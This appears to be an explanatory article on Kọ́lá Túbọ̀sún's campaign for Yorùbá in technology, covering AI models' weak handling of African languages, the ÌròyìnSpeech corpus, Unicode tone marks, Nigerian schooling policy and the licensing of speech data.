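Machines still handled African languages poorly overall a year after Túbọ̀sún's talk. At the same workshop, Atnafu Lambebo Tonja, a researcher in Abu Dhabi, summarised tests on 15 African languages by saying that current models were "unable to process speech" in them. The other papers show that this is too sweeping for speech technology as a whole, but it is a fair warning about general-purpose AI models. Nothing in the proceedings suggests that a Yorùbá speaker could yet watch the interview in Yorùbá as Túbọ̀sún watched it in English. A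 company may have released a tool for this since then, so the question is worth checking again every few months.

### Is the gap closing?

Newer models handle African languages better in some respects. Azime and colleagues give results for two generations of Gemma, Google's family of freely downloadable models, at the same size. Gemma 2 scored 80.6 in English and averaged 43.5 in the African languages. Gemma 3 scored slightly lower in English, at 79.5, but averaged 52.6 in the African languages, which cut the gap from 37 points to 27. The translation score, however, fell from 39.1 to 33.1.

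The *AfriScience-MT* results are similarly mixed. Between Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 3.1, translation from Yorùbá improved by nearly ten points and translation into Yorùbá by about one. For Swahili, *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports nearly the same score for GPT-4o (33.98) and the much newer GPT-5.4 (33.50). All these models have successors, so the results don't establish how well the best systems now handle Yorùbá.

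### Are the companies to blame?

The link between data and performance is fairly well established. Azime and colleagues compared the amount of web text in each of the 14 languages with how well GPT-4o performed in it. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two rankings matched perfectly, was 0.85 for identifying topics and 0.64 for translation. They advise caution because 14 languages is a small sample. The correlation also doesn't show why the text is missing, and neglect is one possible reason.

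One comparison in their results does suggest that developers' choices make a large difference to how well models handle African languages. GPT-4.1 and the larger Gemma 2 score almost the same in English, at 81.0 and 80.6, but GPT-4.1 is more than 23 points ahead in the African languages. Both developers could draw on the same internet, so a shortage of African text online cannot be the whole explanation. Azime and colleagues suggest that the makers of closed models may have more or better training data. GPT-4.1 may also be a bigger model, though OpenAI has not published its size. Both explanations involve choices made by the developer.

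There is also evidence that AI companies give African languages low priority. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* notes that Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three major models of 2024, had no African languages on their lists of officially supported languages. Michael Leventhal, who runs AI projects at the Malian organisation RobotsMali, told Prospect that Google had language researchers but lacked expertise in African languages. Túbọ̀sún had said something similar about Google's translation team in 2016. This evidence doesn't reveal the companies' reasons, because a firm would release the same product whether it was indifferent to Yorùbá or had calculated Adégbọlá's person-dollar value and found it too low.

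Government policy also contributes to the problem. *Where Are We?* (2025), which tested leading language models on a benchmark called Sahara, traces differences in their performance to differences in data, which it traces to national language policies. Túbọ̀sún made a similar complaint in Boston. He said that having English as Nigeria's official language had held back many Nigerian languages, and that no school in the country taught in a Nigerian language.

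## What does he ask of companies, governments and African speakers?

Túbọ̀sún asks technology companies for fairly ordinary things. He told Olisakwe in 2020 that there was no reason for a computer in Nigeria to underline Nigerian names in red, since the owner chooses a country when setting it up. He wanted a "Nigerian English" setting that would leave local expressions alone. He also wanted satnav voices in Yorùbá, Igbo, Edo and Igbanke, and product manuals in Hausa or Ibani. He said companies owed Nigerians some of this "if they want to continue to profit from us". Since the Èṣù correction, he has also wanted linguists, not only engineers, to work on Google Translate.

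He blames African companies too. In early 2018 he told Naza Amaeze Okoli, in the interview *Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún*, that the lack of voice assistants in African languages was an indictment of both the tech giants and the continent's own tech community. In Seoul that January, in the talk on KTravula, he complained that hardly any Nigerian cash machine offered a local language, which kept people who spoke no English out of the banks. Banks could fix that without AI, because a cash machine shows a small set of fixed phrases that a translator could translate quickly.

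### What the companies did

In 2011 Twitter opened its site to translation into many languages, none of them African, and Túbọ̀sún led a group that pressed for Yorùbá. Twitter agreed by 2014, and his team translated Twitter's standard glossary. His website describes the campaign as a success that ended in a launch. He was less enthusiastic at Sussex in 2019, saying only that Twitter "tried to create" a Yorùbá platform.

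He admits in *Yorùbá in Unicode* (2026) that the campaign also overlooked how Twitter counted accents. Tweets were then limited to 140 characters, and each accent counted separately, so "Kola" took up four characters and "Kólá" six, leaving less room for anybody who wrote Yorùbá properly.

Google's 2019 Nigerian English voice was closer to what Túbọ̀sún wanted. He had argued that people trust technology more when they recognise themselves in it, but some Nigerians hated the voice because it sounded like them. Some objected to a "local" voice, and he recalled others asking why they would want to hear one that sounded like their own. Lagos drivers found it useful, but it gave directions in English, so it didn't help people who wanted them in Yorùbá.

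His most technical demand is addressed to the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for storing characters. In *Yorùbá in Unicode* he asks it to give ọ̀, ọ́, ẹ̀ and ẹ́ a single number each. The very similar Vietnamese letters ộ and ệ have single numbers because the Consortium encoded them before it froze its rules on combined letters. He finds it galling that the Consortium has added emoji since then.

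By his own account of the rules, though, the new characters would make little difference. The Consortium guarantees that text in its standard form will stay in that form under every later version. Software would therefore split a new single ọ̀ back into ọ plus an accent whenever it standardised a text. His request would work only if the Consortium broke this guarantee, which protects everyone else's text.

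The new characters would also not solve the search problem he describes in the same paper. He gets different results for "Kólá Túbọ̀sún" and "Kola Tubosun" because the spellings differ, however a computer stores them. The British Library's catalogue has a similar problem because cataloguers who could not type the dot under a letter used a cedilla or a hook instead. Search companies and libraries could fix both problems by ignoring accents when matching words and treating the lookalike marks as the same. They could do this without the Consortium, so they are probably the better people to ask.

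### Schools and examinations

The main thing he wants from the Nigerian government is teaching in Nigerian languages. He told Olisakwe that the National Policy on Education of 1977 had recommended teaching children in their mother tongue for the first three years of life. When he looked up the policy during the interview, the recommendation was no longer there. Few schools had followed it anyway. Private nurseries taught in English because parents preferred it, and public primary schools took children only from the age of six, too late for the recommendation to apply.

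He cites a Welsh-medium school he visited in 2016 as evidence that another way is possible. Many of its pupils came from English-speaking homes, and he says they did better than pupils at English-medium schools. The example suggests that a whole curriculum can be taught in a small language, which many Nigerians doubt. But it fits his purpose oddly, because those children were learning in a language they did not speak at home, as Nigerian children do in English. Families also choose Welsh-medium schools, so the better results may come partly from the families.

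In 2022 the government went further than Túbọ̀sún had asked and adopted a policy of teaching in the mother tongue through all six years of primary school. In November 2025 the education minister, Tunji Alausa, announced that the government had cancelled the policy and that English would be the language of instruction at every level. He blamed mother-tongue teaching for mass examination failures in some parts of the country. The cancellation was a clear defeat for what Túbọ̀sún wants. He had said in Boston that April that no Nigerian school taught in a Nigerian language. That was probably an exaggeration, but if it was even roughly right, the policy cannot have caused many failures, and cancelling it changed little in the classroom.

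He also wants the Nigerian government to standardise Nigerian English, test it in the school-leaving examinations, and change the oral English syllabus so that pupils no longer lose marks for a Nigerian accent. Until then, he thinks, Nigerians can hardly expect foreign companies to take their English seriously. At Sussex he also questioned why universities turn away students who lack a good grade in English, and asked his audience to imagine a university rejecting Einstein for that reason.

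### Publishing as a way to make data

Túbọ̀sún advises speakers to get an expression into print often if they want the Oxford English Dictionary and Google to accept it, because both work from published text. He told the fiction writer Olisakwe that this was "the best way to game it". The dictionary had just added 29 Nigerian English entries, which he said came from expressions in regular use in print. He also urged writers like Olisakwe to insist on their own phrasing when editors object.

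He wants more translation into African languages as well as out of them. If stories are translated only into English and French, he told Open Country Mag, those languages get most of the benefit. Translating into Yorùbá forces the language to grow. When he translated the American poet Emily Grosholz's *Childhood*, he needed a word for snow. The usual one, *yìnyín*, also means ice, so he made up *ìrìdídì*, "frozen mist". In an essay for The Linguist about the translation, Túbọ̀sún counts "corpus building" among the benefits, because it affects the language's future in technology.

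OlongoAfrica, the literary magazine he edits, applies the idea to other languages. In February 2026 it published the second volume of *Lingua*, which he edited with Salawu Olajide. According to Brittle Paper (2026), the volume has ten published stories translated into ten languages, from Somali and Amharic to Ewe and Zulu, with recorded readings, all free online. The editors hope to build corpora this way. Ten short stories, one per language, are a tiny amount of training data, and for now they are mostly useful to readers. The editors also recognize that translation can't be enough. Unless people write new work in African languages, there will be little to translate from those languages into others.

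Túbọ̀sún has worked longest on the tools that writers need. His group released free keyboard software in 2016. He says people have downloaded and shared it hundreds of times, which is not many for a language with tens of millions of speakers. He also helped collect the letters for Google's Gboard, but it can't type everything he now wants.

He now also wants two new tone marks. Some Yorùbá syllables rise or fall in pitch, and the standard spelling shows this by doubling the vowel and putting an accent on each half. People won't double the vowels in their own names. In *Marking Contour Tones in Yorùbá* (2026), he gives the example of Fáàjuyì, which means that Ifá, the deity of divination, did not let honour go to waste. People with this name write it Fájuyì, which means the opposite. He proposes Fâjuyì, with a circumflex for a falling pitch, and a caron (as in ǎ) for a rising one. His keyboard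 can now put both marks on all the Yorùbá vowels, including the dotted ones, which Gboard cannot do.

### His research, and two corpora that look like one

Better keyboards can't restore the marks missing from text that people have already typed. Túbọ̀sún co-wrote *Improving Yorùbá Diacritic Restoration* (2020) as part of a team of seven led by Iroro Orife. The paper treats restoring the marks as a kind of translation, from unmarked Yorùbá into marked Yorùbá. The team's main contribution was to expand the training text, which had been mostly biblical, to millions of words from over a dozen sources. They then tested their programs on modern news.

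In a more recent test, Túbọ̀sún, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus*, used a deliberately simple program that picks the most likely marked form of each word based on the word beside it. When they trained it on two collections together, it got about 87% of words right. Roughly one word in eight was still wrong, so a person would have to check the result.

His other research has been on recorded speech and involves two Yorùbá corpora, which his website treats as one. It says that ÌròyìnSpeech was first presented with Google researchers in 2020 and expanded in 2023. But in Imminent's *Making Machines Speak Yorùbá*, a 2024 report on the project, Túbọ̀sún describes the Google corpus as an earlier, smaller work that he hoped to replicate on a larger scale.

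| | Google corpus | ÌròyìnSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Made at Google in 2019 | Begun in 2022 with a €20,000 grant |
| Size | About 5 hours | About 42 hours |
| Paper | 2020 | 2023 |
| Túbọ̀sún's co-authors | Gutkin, Demirşahin, Kjartansson, Rivera | Ógúnrèmí, Aremu, Orife, Adelani |

Túbọ̀sún is the only person on both lists. The Google corpus was free to use, but he thought it was too short to do much more than show what was possible.

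For ÌròyìnSpeech, the team prepared about 23,000 sentences. They took some from news collections, wrote others, and adapted others from short stories that Túbọ̀sún had translated. They checked the tone marks word by word and replaced most foreign names so that readers would not slip into English pronunciation mid-sentence. Eighty volunteers then recorded 250 lines each in a portable booth. Ógúnrèmí, Túbọ̀sún and colleagues (2023), in *ÌròyìnSpeech*, give the total as 42 hours: 26 from the volunteers, ten from two people whose voices the team used for speech synthesis, and six that members of the public recorded online. This means about 36 hours were recorded in the studio, though the abstract says all 42 were.

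The most useful result for Túbọ̀sún's argument is a comparison of synthetic voices. The team trained the same kind of program twice, once on text with diacritics and once without, and 70 listeners rated the voices on a scale of 1 to 5. The male voice scored 3.98 with diacritics and 1.86 without, and the female voice scored 2.82 with them and 1.50 without. For speech recognition, the team adapted a program that others had trained on 128 languages. The best version made about one error for every four words, which is too many for reliable dictation.

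In October 2026 Túbọ̀sún and colleagues released the sentences separately, 24,905 of them after cleaning. More than 60% of the lines had letters stored inconsistently, which months of checking by eye had missed. They used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write and run the scripts for their analysis. Using it for programming and counting doesn't show what Túbọ̀sún thinks of Claude's Yorùbá.

### Does spelling matter or not?

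Túbọ̀sún, who has spent twenty years on tone marks, defended the spelling *Ówàḿbẹ̀* against people who wanted *Ówàńbẹ̀*. The linguist Ayọ̀ Bámgbóṣé's 1965 reform proposals, which Túbọ̀sún quotes in *Yorùbá in Unicode*, support the other side, since they spell this sound with an n in all cases. Túbọ̀sún compared the m to the English word "input", which people pronounce "imput" because of the p after the n. As a boy he had bristled when teachers wrote his name as Túnbọ̀sún, but he later accepted that this was the form used in other Yorùbá dialects.

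Most of the tension disappears because tone marks, unlike the choice between m and n, distinguish words. In his September 2025 essay, he says outright that standards exist, but he objects to imposing them on an artist, especially outside the classroom.

Names like Fájuyì are harder. By his analysis, the usual spelling reverses the meaning, yet he says people with the name are free to keep it. He can accept this because he wants full diacritics mainly in dictionaries, teaching and software. A dictionary could print Fájuyì as the family writes it and give Fâjuyì as the pronunciation. That seems a fair compromise, but somebody has to compile these spellings and pronunciations, and until then a program reading Fájuyì in a newspaper will mispronounce it.

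His prediction that speech technology will make spelling matter less is harder to defend, because the people who build the technology still need properly marked text. The ÌròyìnSpeech voices got much worse without diacritics. His own speech synthesizer, TTSYoruba, also depends on them. It builds speech from 651 recordings of syllables and vowels, choosing each one by its tone mark and the tone before it. In *A Situational Speech Synthesizer for Yorùbá* (Túbọ̀sún, Olúòkun and colleagues, 2026), 50 people rated its pronunciation of names, giving it an average of 4.55 out of 5 for intelligibility and 4.08 for naturalness, though many found it slow. Túbọ̀sún and his colleagues concede that people who can't type tone marks can't use the synthesizer without help.

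### More money, and the question of who profits

Far more money is available for this work now than when Túbọ̀sún's team got its €20,000. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of about $5 million to Masakhane, an African language research organisation, for models and tools. In August 2026 Masakhane's African Languages Hub chose 26 projects for LINGUA Africa, a grant programme unrelated to OlongoAfrica's *Lingua*. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications for grants of up to $250,000. The chosen projects cover over 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, according to Microsoft, one of the partners.

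The new data also fills gaps that ÌròyìnSpeech left. ÌròyìnSpeech's volunteers read prepared sentences in the standard Yorùbá of Nigerian broadcasting, which differs from how people talk to a phone. African Next Voices, a project in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, records both read and spontaneous speech in 17 languages, including Yorùbá. Its leaders, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, say in *African languages for AI* (2025) that it covers everyday conversation, health, farming and finance.

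Anuoluwapo Aremu, who worked on ÌròyìnSpeech and names Túbọ̀sún as a mentor, helped make YORULECT, a collection of matching speech and text in Standard Yorùbá and the Ifẹ̀, Ìjẹ̀bú and Ìlàjẹ dialects. In Global Voices' *A group of Nigerian linguists are training AI tools on Yoruba language*, Aremu says existing speech recognition and translation systems did badly on the dialects until the team trained them further.

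All this supports his view that people can fix the shortage of data, but it doesn't oblige any company to release a Yorùbá product. Much of the money also comes from abroad, although his 2024 report asked for more effort from African organisations. Meta helped fund African Next Voices, and Google's charitable arm and Microsoft are partners in LINGUA Africa.

An obvious objection is that if speakers give their voices and sentences away, the companies with the most computing power can make the most use of them, and may then sell the result back to the speakers. The ÌròyìnSpeech volunteers received a small payment and a gift, and the team members were not paid directly. But a company that sees little profit in Yorùbá is more likely to support it if the data costs nothing, and students and small Nigerian firms can use free data too. Google also gave away its own corpus, so the benefit has gone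 both ways.

Túbọ̀sún has not really answered the objection. In 2024 he hoped ÌròyìnSpeech would help people make "commercial or research products", but did not say what speakers should get in return. The sentences released in 2026 have a licence that forbids commercial use. According to the paper, some of the source texts already had that restriction and the team could no longer separate them out, so the licence may not reflect a change of mind. Some of the sentences are in the public domain anyway, through Mozilla's Common Voice project. He has been firmer about TTSYoruba, whose design nobody may use commercially without his written permission, but that protects the designer rather than the speakers.

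Other researchers have gone further. Marivate and colleagues say African Next Voices pays its contributors fairly and sets out their rights over the data. They also point to new licences such as the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which sets easier terms for users in developing countries than for those in rich ones. Such a licence would let a student in Ìbàdàn use the recordings freely and still leave room to negotiate terms with Google.
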